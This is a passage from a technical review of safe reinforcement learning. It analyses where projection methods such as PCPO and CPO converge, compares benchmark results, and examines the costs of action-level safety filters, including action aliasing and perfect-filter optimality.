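Each update therefore chooses the safe policy that maximises the estimated gain minus a penalty for moving far. As *Optimization over Sparse Support-Preserving Sets* (2025) notes for the equivalent minimisation problem, this expression comes from a bound on the true objective, so a short enough step cannot worsen that objective. At $(2,2)$, however, the gradient is zero, so the gain term vanishes and a single projection from there chooses a safe policy by distance alone.

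Cao and colleagues prove a similar property for SCPO, their method of projecting onto a safe set measured from trials. Every nonzero projected update points in a direction that improves the task objective, and under standard assumptions the objective converges. It may not converge to the best safe value, because SCPO searches only among combinations of stored updates.

Ordinary projected gradient ascent stops on the boundary when the gradient of the return, $g$, is perpendicular to the boundary and points out of the safe set. At $(0.2,1.8)$ the gradient is $(3.6,3.6)$, and the projection returns each step to the point where it started. This is a *KKT point*, a point that meets the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. On the boundary, the condition is $g=\nu a$ for some $\nu\ge0$, where $a$ is the gradient of the cost, so every small change that raises the return also raises the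 cost.

### Where PCPO stops

PCPO's reward step follows $H^{-1}g$ instead of $g$, and its projection moves back along $L^{-1}a$, where $L$ defines the distance. Setting the whole update to zero shows that PCPO stops on the boundary when the two movements cancel:

$$H^{-1}g=c\,L^{-1}a,\qquad c>0.$$

For the KL projection, $L=H$ and the condition reduces to $g=ca$, so PCPO stops at a KKT point. For the L2 projection, $L=I$ and the condition becomes $H^{-1}g=ca$, or $g=cHa$. This is a KKT point only if $Ha$ is parallel to $a$, which is not true in general. Yang and colleagues derive both conditions in the PCPO paper and call both kinds of point stationary, but with the L2 projection, PCPO may stop at a point that is not stationary for the constrained problem and can have better safe policies right next to it.

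In the driving example, let $H$ have 1 and 4 on its diagonal. The L2 condition requires $2(2-x)=c$ and $18(2-y)=4c$. Together with $x+y=2$, this gives $c=36/13$ and a stopping point of about $(0.62,1.38)$. With small enough steps, the L2 version settles there, with a return of −5.33.

| Procedure | Final policy | Return |
|---|---|---|
| One projection, straight-line distance | (1, 1) | −10 |
| PCPO, L2 projection | (0.62, 1.38) | −5.33 |
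| PCPO, KL projection | (0.2, 1.8) | −3.6 |
| Projected gradient ascent | (0.2, 1.8) | −3.6 |
| One projection, weighted by curvature | (0.2, 1.8) | −3.6 |

More training does not help the L2 version, because even if it starts at the best safe policy, its next update moves away from it. The gradient there is $g=(3.6,3.6)$, but the reward step follows $H^{-1}g=(3.6,0.9)$, which raises side-road speed more because changing that speed affects the policy's behaviour less. The straight-line projection then lowers both speeds by the same amount, so the car ends up faster on side roads and slower on the motorway than under the best safe policy.

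This contradicts part of Theorem 4.1 in the PCPO paper. According to the theorem, if no singular value of $H$ exceeds 1, the L2 version improves the objective whenever its step is short enough. Dividing $H$ by 4 in the example meets that condition without changing the direction of $H^{-1}g$, but the update still moves from the best safe policy to a worse one. The proof shows that $g^\top H^{-1}\Delta$ is positive for an update $\Delta$ and then assumes that the estimated gain $g^\top\Delta$ is at least as large, but in the example the estimated gain is zero.

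This difficulty has long been known in optimisation from *two-metric projection* methods, which scale the gradient with one matrix and measure the projection with another. Schmidt, Kim and Sra, in *Projected Newton-type Methods in Machine Learning*, warn that the obvious version may fail to improve the objective however small the step. Mestdagh, Goussard and Orban (2020), in *Scaled Projected-Directions Methods with Application to Transmission Tomography*, trace the warning to a 1982 paper by Dimitri Bertsekas and describe his remedy for problems in which each variable has its own lower bound. His algorithm drops the parts of the gradient that push against a bound before rescaling the rest.

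*A study on two-metric projection methods* (Wu and Xie, 2024) proves that, with a remedy of this kind, the method reaches an approximate first-order optimum even when the objective is not convex. For a tolerance $\epsilon$, the number of iterations grows at most like $\epsilon^{-3}$, or $\epsilon^{-2}$ with additional scaling. The scaling matrix must not mix a variable held at its bound with any other variable. For a bound on one variable, this means that $Ha$ is parallel to $a$. A safety cost usually depends on many of a network's weights, so PCPO is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

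Using the same metric for the gradient step and the projection avoids the problem. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) uses the Fisher matrix for both, in a different algorithm.

The KL projection has a further advantage because PCPO's shortened steps, which slow it down along the way, let it settle near the optimum. When $H=I$, the two versions coincide. With a trust region of radius 0.5, PCPO moves from $(0.3,1.7)$, close to the optimum, to about $(0.22,1.78)$ and raises the return from −3.70 to −3.60. CPO's formula uses the full radius, overshoots to $(-0.05,2.05)$ and lowers the return to −4.24, so CPO needs a smaller trust region or a line search that also checks the return.

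Reaching a KKT point does not guarantee a good policy, however. Yang and colleagues give the example of maximising $5x^2-y^2$ subject to $x+y\le-1$, where the objective can grow without limit. Starting from $(0.5,-2)$, PCPO with the KL projection stopped at a local solution, while the L2 version kept reaching higher values. The only boundary point where $g$ is parallel to $a$ is $(0.25,-1.25)$, which has the lowest value on the boundary. In their robot experiments, neither version consistently earned more reward. The L2 version earned more after about 2,250 updates on a task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, but converged to a poor policy on one where a point mass gathers objects.

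### Lost return without caution

Every policy in the table has a cost of exactly 2, which uses the whole allowance. The policy at $(1,1)$ still earns 6.4 less than the best safe policy because it uses too much of that allowance on side-road speed, which brings little return. Checking only for unused allowance would not reveal this loss.

A projected policy is also cautious only if something keeps it away from safe behaviour. We can test whether the projection is responsible by comparing the policy with that of a hypothetical method that maximises return directly over the same estimated feasible set. Any loss that both methods share comes from the estimate.

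With 45 metres of clear road, the car in the earlier braking example can safely drive at up to 30 m/s. If the safety model uses a braking deceleration of only 5 m/s² instead of 10, the estimated limit is about 21 m/s. Projecting a policy that proposes 35 m/s reduces its speed to 21 m/s, and a method that maximises speed within the estimated limit also chooses 21 m/s. Both results are about 9 m/s below the true safe limit, and a better projection would not recover any of that speed.

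Such underestimates are often deliberate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (2023) describes a method that uses a critic intended to give an upper bound on the danger, and samples actions until one passes the critic's test. Gros and colleagues point out that the exact safe set can be too hard to compute, so engineers may need a simpler convex set that fits inside it. Safe actions outside the simpler set are then unavailable to every method.

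An estimate of the feasible region can start too small and grow during training. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that alternates between evaluating the policy, identifying its feasible region and improving the policy. The paper proves that the region only grows and that the policy converges to the best safe one. Caution early in training may therefore disappear if the method keeps updating its estimate.

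Added safety margins also shrink the safe set, whichever method chooses the policy. In Lin and Xu's simulated drone flights, for example, the filter treats each obstacle as larger than it is. But a margin lowers the return more when the policy comes from a single projection. If the limit in the driving example falls from 2 to 1.8, the best available return drops from −3.6 to −4.36, a loss of 0.76. The return after a single straight-line projection drops from −10 to −12.1, a loss of 2.1. This loss is 2.78 times as large, the same factor as before, because the projection again takes too much of the reduction from motorway speed.

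### Linearisation and non-convex sets

CPO and PCPO both replace the true cost with a linear estimate, which can be too high or too low depending on how the cost curves. Suppose a policy has speed 1, its cost is the square root of its speed, and the cost limit is 1.2. The linear estimate allows a speed of only 1.40, although 1.44 would be safe, so the update is more cautious than it needs to be. If the cost is instead the square of the speed, the estimate allows 1.10, slightly above the highest safe speed of 1.095, so the new policy can violate the limit.

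The caution shrinks quickly as steps get smaller. Belouadah and colleagues bound the error by a constant times the square of the step length, so halving the step divides the bound by four. In the square-root example, a second update from 1.40 allows almost exactly 1.44. Projection is particularly weak only when its correction is long. In the earlier two-weight example, where the policy started far above its limit, PCPO's step was 1.58 times as long as CPO's, so its error bound is 2.5 times as large.

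If the safe set is not convex, projection can select a worse safe policy even when the estimate is exact. For example, a car heading straight for an obstacle must deviate at least 1 metre to the left or at least 1.5 metres to the right. Each metre of deviation reduces the return by 3 units on the left, where the ground is rough, and by 1 on the right. Projection selects the left because it is closer, which gives a return of −3, while passing on the right would give −1.5. Comparing the returns of both sides would lead to the correct choice, so the error in this case comes from the projection.

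Small updates cause a different problem, which also affects CPO. Suppose a lorry is about to cross the road ahead. A car can pass behind it at 8 m/s or less, or in front of it at 16 m/s or more, and a higher speed earns more return. A policy that starts at 6 m/s and changes by at most 1 m/s per update gets stuck at 8 m/s. PCPO steps into the forbidden range and projects back, while CPO never finds a safe policy above 8 m/s within its trust region. Both earn less than the faster safe policies would because neither can cross the gap in one update.

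### Caution that projection adds

With several limits, projection alone can make a policy too cautious. Yang and colleagues suggest extending PCPO to this case with alternating projections, which correct for one limit after another. This finds a policy that meets all the limits, but not necessarily the nearest one. If we add the limit $y\le1$ to the driving example, the best safe policy becomes $(1,1)$. Projecting from $(2,2)$ onto $x+y\le2$ reaches it in one step. Starting with $y\le1$ instead gives $(2,1)$, and then projecting onto $x+y\le2$ gives $(1.5,0.5)$. The car now drives more slowly on the motorway than either limit requires, and its return is −20.5 instead of −10.

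Repeating small steps reduces this effect but does not quite remove it. With ordinary gradient steps of size 0.05 and the same unfavourable order, the policy settles near $(1.09,0.91)$, with a return of about −11.5. The gap closes as the step size goes to zero.

*LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) describes the same weakness in larger problems, where correcting for constraints one at a time shrinks the effective reward step as the number of constraints grows. Its algorithm handles the relevant constraints together, in coordinates based on the Fisher matrix. Lim and Yoo also note that nearly parallel constraint gradients make updates fragile and conservative even for direct methods, so projecting in sequence is only part of the problem.

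Projection is therefore not always conservative. Projecting once or mixing two metrics can lose a lot of return, but in the example both use the full allowance. Direct methods can also be overcautious, as when a fixed penalty is too large or a Lagrange multiplier overshoots. Yang and colleagues suggest that even CPO's line search may add some caution, because it usually makes the steps smaller.

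## How much reward do policy projection methods give up in practice?

In a 2020 comparison, PCPO earned more reward than CPO with fewer constraint violations, but in a 2026 comparison it earned far less reward than CPO on two walking tasks.

### PCPO's original experiments

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on four tasks. In *gather*, a simulated robot earns reward for collecting green apples but may pick up only a few red fruit. In *circle*, it earns reward for running around a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower safe area. In *grid*, the policy controls traffic lights and should keep vehicles moving without holding a light red for more than 7 seconds in a row. In *bottleneck*, it steers self-driving vehicles through a merge and should not keep human drivers at low speed for more than 10 seconds. The team ran gather and circle with both a point mass and a four-legged robot, for a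 total of six experiments with five training runs each.

On average, PCPO earned about 15% more reward than the methods it was compared with, with 3.5 times fewer constraint violations. The gap in violations between PCPO and CPO was much larger with the point mass, where PCPO reached the same reward with 66 times fewer violations on the circle task and 15 times fewer on gather. On the two traffic tasks, where the cost limit was zero, PCPO still had some violations, but fewer than CPO. The published curves include a Lagrangian method and a fixed penalty only for the point mass, so CPO was the only constrained method available for comparison in the other four experiments.

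The violation counts in the comparisons at equal reward are totals over all of training, so a method that gets under the limit quickly will score well on them even if its final policy is no better than any other method's.

### The Safety Gymnasium benchmark

The twelve-algorithm comparison by Belouadah and colleagues uses nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated robot tasks. Five are locomotion tasks, including Ant, Humanoid and Hopper, in which moving too fast incurs cost. In the four navigation tasks, a point mass or a car must reach goals while avoiding unsafe areas. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with five random seeds and a cost limit of 25. The scores cover the last fifth of training and are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the values.

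The table gives return and cost for PCPO and three methods that do not project. EPO is a penalty method in which a separate network adjusts the shape of the penalty.

| Task | PCPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,729 at 18.5 | 3,056 at 19.6 | 3,134 at 24.3 | 2,755 at 13.9 |
| Humanoid | 4,706 at 14.7 | 6,213 at 18.3 | 6,415 at 25.5 | 5,746 at 13.1 |
| Hopper | 1,113 at 22.5 | 1,639 at 28.1 | 607 at 22.6 | 1,340 at 12.1 |
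| PointGoal | 19.8 at 27.1 | 22.6 at 26.9 | 21.8 at 22.0 | 20.2 at 24.6 |

PCPO earned 43% less reward than CPO on Ant and 24% less on Humanoid, and both gaps are well outside the 95% confidence intervals. It earned 32% less on Hopper, but its interval there is so wide (plus or minus 520) that the difference may be due to chance. On Hopper, CPO also broke the limit, and PCPO earned more than the Lagrangian method.

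Caution does not explain PCPO's losses on Ant and Humanoid. PCPO left between a quarter and two fifths of its cost allowance unused, but EPO earned 59% more reward on Ant and 22% more on Humanoid at a lower cost. A robot that usually walks slowly but occasionally breaks the speed limit could produce scores like PCPO's, and so could one that often falls over.

PointGoal is a clearer case, because PCPO earned 12% less reward than CPO there even though it exceeded the cost limit by 2.1. Its low return therefore points to poor optimisation rather than too much caution.

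CUP, which projects by gradient descent, shows the same pattern. On Ant it earned a reward of 2,840 at a cost of 26.6, slightly over the limit. On PointButton, a navigation task, it earned less reward at a higher cost (3.6 at 30.1) than either CPO (7.0 at 25.0) or PPO-Lagrangian (9.1 at 24.1).

Direct methods can also score low. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) introduced C-TRPO, which reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies, so no update needs correcting afterwards. In the benchmark, C-TRPO matched CPO's reward on Ant but got 12% less reward on Humanoid. On PointGoal its reward was 19.3, slightly less than PCPO's, though it stayed within the limit.

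### How CSPO corrects violations

The best return within the limit on all four tasks in the table belonged to CSPO, the algorithm that Belouadah and colleagues were proposing. (It did not win everywhere. On HalfCheetah, another locomotion task, FOCOPS earned 43% more within the limit.) CSPO is a Lagrangian method with an extra penalty,

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\frac{\max(0,\,b(\theta))^2}{\|a\|^2},$$

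where $b(\theta)$ is the estimated amount by which a policy with weights $\theta$ exceeds the cost limit, $a$ is again the cost gradient, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The shortest distance back to the linearised limit is $b/\|a\|$, and the penalty pulls the policy back by a fraction $\alpha$ of that distance, before the learning rate scales the step.

Suppose a policy's cost is 2 over the limit and $\alpha=0.5$. If the cost changes slowly, with $\|a\|=1$, the policy is a distance of 2 from the limit and the correction has length 1. If the cost changes steeply, with $\|a\|=4$, the distance is only 0.5 and the correction has length 0.25. Without the division by $\|a\|^2$, the correction in the second case would have length 4, eight times the distance to the limit, and the policy would end up far inside the safe set.

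Adding the penalty does not change the KKT points of the original problem, because the penalty is zero for every policy within the limit and, since it is squared, its slope is also zero at the limit. At the best safe policy in the earlier driving example, $(0.2,1.8)$, the penalty's gradient is zero, whereas PCPO with the L2 projection moves away from that point.

Belouadah and colleagues suggest that CUP and FOCOPS can perform worse because their projections lack this property. This may explain part of the gap, but PCPO with the KL projection also stops at KKT points, so the property cannot explain the gap for that version. Training may also fail to reach the right KKT points. For an idealised version of CSPO, the bound on the number of updates grows as $\epsilon^{-6}$, so halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by 64.

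CSPO also differs from PCPO in nearly everything else, including its use of PPO's clipped objective and many small gradient steps per batch of data. A fairer test of the correction is to compare CSPO with PPO-Lagrangian, which is CSPO with $\alpha=0$. On Ant, CSPO earned a reward of 3,232 and PPO-Lagrangian 3,134, so the correction accounts for about 100 of the 1,500 points that separate CSPO from PCPO. The gap between CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian is far wider on Hopper, so the correction seems to matter much more there.

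### Recovery from violations

Projection methods should recover well from violations, because they are designed to bring the policy back within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues measured how many rounds of training each algorithm took to get back under the limit after a violation, and what share of its earlier return it had at that point. They report detailed results for CUP.

CSPO took an average of 2.3 to 8.2 rounds to recover, depending on the task, and CUP took 6.3 to 38.5. CUP was slower than CSPO on all nine tasks and slower than PPO-Lagrangian on seven. CUP's learned multiplier probably brings back some of the Lagrangian method's delay. PCPO has no such multiplier, so we can conclude little about it from these results. CUP had the fewest violations on Humanoid, however, with 36 against 101 for CSPO. APPO, an augmented Lagrangian method, recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid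 and HalfCheetah.

CUP gave up little return while recovering from constraint violations. Its return afterwards was 85% to 107% of its return before, and was higher than before on six of the nine tasks. For CSPO the range was 91% to 101%. But this measure favours methods that recover slowly, because ordinary training continues to improve the policy during a long violation.

### What could explain the reversal?

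The step size probably explains part of the difference between the 2020 and 2026 results. The 2026 benchmark allowed a trust region of up to $\delta=0.01$ for both CPO and PCPO, a hundred times the 2020 setting. The smaller setting hurts CPO more than PCPO, because it divides the largest violation that CPO can remove in one update by 10. A violation that takes CPO one update to remove at the larger setting may take ten at the smaller one, and nearly all of these updates do nothing to optimise reward. PCPO can leave the trust region, so it still needs only one update. This would give PCPO fewer cumulative violations than CPO, as in 2020, but the effect should be much smaller at $\delta=0.01$.

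That does not explain PCPO's low return in 2026. The cause may be PCPO's shortened step, which loses the most return when the changes that raise return also raise cost. In the locomotion tasks, higher speed raises both, so the loss may well be large. But this explanation fits Ant less well, because PCPO's average cost there was well under the limit, where the projection leaves many reward steps unchanged.

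Short steps matter more when training ends early. On the circle task with the four-legged robot, the 2020 runs used 100,000 samples per update for at least 2,250 updates, or at least 225 million samples in total. The 2026 runs stopped at 10 million. Training PCPO for longer would help show whether it is merely slow, in which case its return should keep rising, or has settled at a poor policy, in which case its return should level off.

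The implementation may also matter. Belouadah and colleagues ran the existing algorithms in OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, and their settings list 15 backtracking steps for PCPO, the same as for CPO. The original PCPO had no line search. If the library's version shortens updates that the projection has already shortened, some of the lost return is not due to projection. The benchmark also gives only one score for PCPO, so we can't tell from it whether the L2 or the KL projection does better.

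Even so, the 2026 figures for CPO and PCPO are the closest thing here to a test of the projection step alone. The two algorithms shared a library, network size, trust region and number of conjugate gradient iterations. Neither was the paper's own method, so there was less reason to tune one more carefully than the other. CSPO, by contrast, used an $\alpha$ chosen for each family of tasks.

### How much scores vary between studies

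Other recent papers describe projection as too cautious without testing it. In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write that policies from PCPO and CUP are often too conservative, but their experiments include neither algorithm. *SB-TRPO* (2025) attributes slow learning and low reward to "projection-based methods", citing CPO as the example, although CPO handles reward and cost in a single optimisation problem. On Humanoid in the 2026 benchmark, CPO was the strongest competitor to CSPO among the methods that stayed within the cost limit.

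The experiments of Sun and colleagues are still useful, because they ran CPO on some of the same tasks.

| Task | CPO in the CSPO benchmark | CPO in Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056 at 19.6 | 3,031 at 14.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,213 at 18.3 | 6,388 at 0.2 |
| PointGoal | 22.6 at 26.9 | 20.0 at 26.5 |

The returns on Ant and Humanoid agree to within 3%, but the cost on Humanoid fell from 18.3 to almost nothing. This may be because Sun and colleagues turned off the randomness in the policy's actions for their final tests, while the CSPO benchmark averaged over training, when the policy still explores. How much of the cost allowance a policy leaves unused can therefore depend on how researchers test it as well as on how they trained it.

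On PointGoal, CPO's return differs by 12% between the two studies, as much as CPO and PCPO differ within the CSPO benchmark, so the gap between the two methods could easily disappear under a different set-up. PCPO's losses of 43% on Ant and 24% on Humanoid are many times larger than the differences between studies on those tasks.

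## Must correcting unsafe actions one at a time cost performance?

PCPO and CUP project whole policies. A safety filter instead replaces each unsafe action $\hat a$ that the policy proposes in state $s$ with the closest safe one:

$$a=\arg\min_{a'}\;\tfrac12\|a'-\hat a\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The filter leaves safe actions unchanged. How much it reduces return depends on how accurately it identifies safe actions and on whether the policy learns with the filter in place.

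### The safety layer

Dalal and colleagues proposed an early filter of this kind, the *safety layer*, in 2018. A network learns from past data to predict the cost of an action as a linear function, $g(s)^\top a+\bar c(s)$, and the layer keeps this prediction at or below a limit $\delta$. With one such constraint the solution is explicit:

$$a=\hat a-\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{g^\top\hat a+\bar c-\delta}{g^\top g}\Big)\,g.$$

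This is the formula for PCPO's L2 projection, with an action in place of a change in the weights. Suppose the proposed action for a car is an acceleration of 2 and a steering input of 1, the predicted cost is $0.5 + 0.3\times\text{acceleration} + 0.4\times\text{steering}$, and the limit is 1. The proposed action has a predicted cost of 1.5, so the layer subtracts $2\times(0.3,0.4)$ and returns $(1.4,0.2)$. It changes the steering more because steering has a larger effect on cost, and the correction doesn't take the effect on return into account.

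Zhang and colleagues tested the layer in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, their 2022 comparison of methods for state-wise constraints. They built every method on TD3, a standard algorithm for policies that choose one definite action in each state. Each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the aim was to have no unsafe steps. The table gives the return and the share of unsafe steps for three of the six tasks. USL is the method the paper proposes.

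| Task | No constraint | Safety layer | Lagrangian | USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 1,382 at 95.3% | 936 at 12.7% | 897 at 27.2% | 966 at 0.6% |
| Drone following a path | 248.8 at 48.4% | 205.9 at 18.8% | 240.5 at 5.8% | 241.7 at 0.2% |
| Driving in traffic | 0.80 at 3.8% | 0.73 at 2.6% | 0.74 at 1.9% | 0.73 at 0.9% |

Excess caution does not explain the safety layer's poor results. On the path-following task, it lost 17% of the unconstrained return and was still unsafe in almost a fifth of its steps. On a fourth task, where a point mass navigates around hazards, it performed almost the same as with no constraint (a return of 13.64 with 5.2% of steps unsafe, against 13.65 with 5.4%).

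Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the linear model and the layer's one-step lookahead. A cost that stays at zero until the violation happens probably makes both problems worse. In the earlier braking example, a car at 30 m/s with 46 metres of clear road has to brake almost at once. But no action causes a collision in the next tenth of a second, so a filter that checks only that far ahead would let the car accelerate.

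### Projection alone

USL, short for Unrolling Safety Layer, replaces the one-step prediction with a critic $Q_c$ that estimates long-run cost. It works in two stages. The first trains the policy to maximise

$$Q(s,\pi(s))-\kappa\max\big(0,\;Q_c(s,\pi(s))-\delta\big),$$

with a fixed penalty weight $\kappa=5$ and a limit $\delta=0.1$. The second corrects each proposed action by up to 20 small steps in the direction that lowers $Q_c$, stopping once the estimate is within the limit. Together the 20 steps can move a control from its maximum of 1 to 0. They do not necessarily lead to the closest safe action, but like a projection they ignore return.

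The paper also tested each stage separately.

| Version | Ant with a speed limit | Drone following a path |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 966 at 0.6% | 241.7 at 0.09% |
| Penalty training only | 1,016 at 5.1% | 242.3 at 0.49% |
| Correction only | 989 at 38.9% | 211.9 at 0.62% |
| No constraint | 1,382 at 95.3% | 244.8 at 24.2% |

(The shares of unsafe steps on the path-following task are about half those in the paper's main results, so these rows are comparable only with each other.)

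On the path-following task, correction alone was about as safe as penalty training but earned 13% less reward. On the speed-limit task, the policy proposed actions so far from safe that correction often failed, and 39% of steps remained unsafe. Correction worked well when the policy had already learned to propose nearly safe actions.

Some of the 13% loss may come from how the policy learned rather than from the filter. In the published algorithm, the critics learn from the corrected actions that the system carried out, but the policy update uses the uncorrected proposals. Gros and colleagues prove that ignoring the projection in this way generally biases the policy gradient. For a policy that chooses one definite action, they derive the correct gradient,

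$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\;M(s)\;\nabla_a A(s,a)\big],$$

where $A$ is the advantage at the action actually carried out. If the filter leaves the proposal alone, $M$ is the identity matrix. If the filter moves the proposal to a flat boundary, $M$ removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to that boundary. For a policy that chooses at random, the correction is simpler. The update combines the probability of the proposed action with the advantage of the executed one.

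### Action aliasing

The corrected gradient is accurate, but the part that $M$ removes may be the part that the policy needs. Suppose an action has two components, the safe actions are those with $a_1\le1$, and the value of an executed action is

$$-(a_1-0.5)^2-(a_2-2)^2.$$

The policy proposes $(3,0)$, and the filter changes this to $(1,0)$. Training raises the second component of the proposal to 2, but the first stays at 3 because the filter changes both 2.9 and 3 to 1. The system therefore ends up carrying out $(1,2)$, which has a value of −0.25, although $(0.5,2)$ is also safe and has a value of 0.

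Unsafe proposals that lie on the same perpendicular outward from the boundary all project to the same safe action, so they produce the same reward and next state. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. If the best safe action is on a flat boundary, aliasing does no harm in the end, because the policy can still learn to move along the boundary. At a corner, where two constraints apply at once, both components of the gradient can vanish, and the policy may get stuck even if a better action lies further along one of the edges.

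Aliasing affects training differently depending on whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the policy learns as usual, and the critic estimates the value of each proposed action, including unsafe ones. An exact critic would be flat in the aliased direction, but a learned critic's errors may leave enough slope for the policy to keep moving. If the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions, and the training algorithm differentiates through the projection. The gradient component in the aliased direction is then exactly zero, regardless of the critic's accuracy.

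Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal value is the same whether the correction of unsafe actions is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. This is the only difference between the two versions. In both, a state leads to a proposed action, the correction turns the proposal into a safe action, and the safe action leads to a reward and a new state.

For some algorithms, even the training updates are identical. A2C, a standard method for stochastic policies, estimates advantages from observed rewards and state values. Relabelling the filter changes neither, so both versions produce the same sequence of policies. The difference matters for algorithms such as TD3, which use a deterministic policy and a critic that evaluates its actions.

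### Penalties for relying on the filter

When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty, $w\|\hat a-a\|^2$, from the reward for the distance between the proposed and executed actions. In the example above, the penalty encourages the policy to lower its first component from 3 to 1. Below 1, the filter no longer changes the action, and the ordinary gradient lowers the component to 0.5.

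When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty cannot restore the missing gradient, so researchers add a term to the policy's training objective. The simplest term is the same squared distance, which moves proposals only to the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic*, a second network that estimates all future penalties following a given proposal. It can also move the policy into the interior of the safe set, away from actions that would need correction later.

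They tested these remedies using TD3 on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs for each setting. The table gives mean returns, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy it shows the best result from four penalty weights, and the last column uses the better of the two remedies, so these figures somewhat overstate how well the remedies perform.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With best remedy |
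|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |
| Obstacle navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |

Without remedies, putting the filter in the policy performed clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs failed to converge. With the best remedy, it performed as well or better, though training took 3 to 12 times as long. Results vary a lot between runs, especially in navigation, where the standard deviations are around 20.

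In navigation, the better remedy raised the mean return from −51.3 to −26.1 with the same safe set, so at least 25 points of the original loss came from poor learning rather than from the constraint. The share due to poor learning could be larger, because the study does not compare any method with the best safe policy.

Penalties can also make a policy conservative. In an energy management task with the filter in the environment, the filter intervened about 17 times on average without a penalty. A penalty weight of 1.0 reduced this to zero, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. In principle, a deterministic policy need not lose any return, because it can propose the best safe action itself and avoid the penalty. A stochastic policy can still lose return, because some of its sampled actions will fall outside the safe set unless it keeps its mean action well inside.

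For A2C, the penalty's weight matters a lot. On the pendulum task, a weight of 0.5 raised the return from −177 to −25 and cut interventions from 170 to 0.5. In navigation, where the best route passes close to obstacles, every weight lowered the return, from −19.5 without a penalty to −56.1 at a weight of 2.0. Interventions rose from 57 to 100, so the penalty disrupted learning there without making the policy more cautious.

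### When a filter costs nothing

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter need not lower the best attainable return at all. Their result concerns constraints that must hold at every step with certainty. An action is safe if every state that could follow it lies in the feasible region. A *perfect* filter $\phi$ meets two conditions:

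1. It always returns a safe action.
2. It leaves every safe action unchanged.

The theorem also assumes that training starts inside the feasible region, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. Under these assumptions, training never leaves the feasible region, whatever actions the policy proposes. A policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered environment is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's return, provided it runs with the same filter.

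The proof compares the best choice in a single state with and without the filter. For any estimate $V$ of the value of future states,

$$\sup_{a\in\mathcal A}\big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,\phi(s,a)]\big\}=\sup_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]\big\}.$$

The policy may propose any action on the left, where the filter corrects it, but may choose only safe actions on the right. The filter outputs only safe actions, by the first condition, and the policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it, by the second. The same set of actions is therefore available on both sides. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, applying either side repeatedly converges to a single value function, so the optimal values are equal.

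The proof holds for any filter that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, even if they aren't the closest safe actions, because an optimal policy can avoid needing replacements. In the earlier two-speed example, a policy trained with the filter can propose $(0.2,1.8)$ itself and get −3.6. Projecting the unconstrained choice does worse, at −10, because the proposal stays fixed.

This result is a strong reply to the charge that filters are inherently conservative, but it doesn't address how easily training finds the best proposals. The theorem preserves any convergence guarantee an algorithm already has, but a neural network trained by gradient descent usually has no guarantee of reaching the best policy. Aliasing is therefore compatible with the theorem. In the example with $a_1\le1$, the policy could propose $(0.5,2)$, but gradient updates never move it there.

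The theorem also does not apply to limits on average cost. If the limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per run, a perfect filter would still block every unsafe step, and a policy that took some might earn more reward.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive fast around a circle inside walls in the other. Both filters replace an unsafe proposed action with one from a learned fallback policy. One filter uses a learned estimate of safety to check the proposed action. The other simulates the action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts it if the car stops safely.

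The simulating filter allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The filter with a learned estimate allowed some, but fewer than CPO or an unfiltered policy whose episodes ended at the first violation. Both filtered policies matched or exceeded the returns of these two baselines. On the circle task, the simulating filter led to a clearly higher return, perhaps because it kept crashes out of the training data.

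The comparison favours the filters in some respects. Their fallback policy trained for 2 million steps beforehand, while the main comparison with CPO used 100,000 or 150,000 steps. CPO's network also had 64 units per layer instead of 256. When trained to convergence, CPO matched the filtered policies on the goal task but still performed worse than the simulating filter on the circle task.

### Filters that are too strict or come too late

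If a filter blocks some safe actions, the right-hand side of the equation covers a smaller set, and training can do no better than the best policy the filter allows. This doesn't reduce performance if the best safe policy never uses the blocked actions. Otherwise, further training can't recover the lost performance, because the filter blocks those actions whenever the policy proposes them.

Many practical filters are too strict in this sense because they replace the true set with a simpler convex set inside it. Oh and colleagues conclude that a "sufficiently permissive" filter does not reduce performance, but their proof covers only exact filters. Their evidence for approximate filters comes from two simulated tasks.

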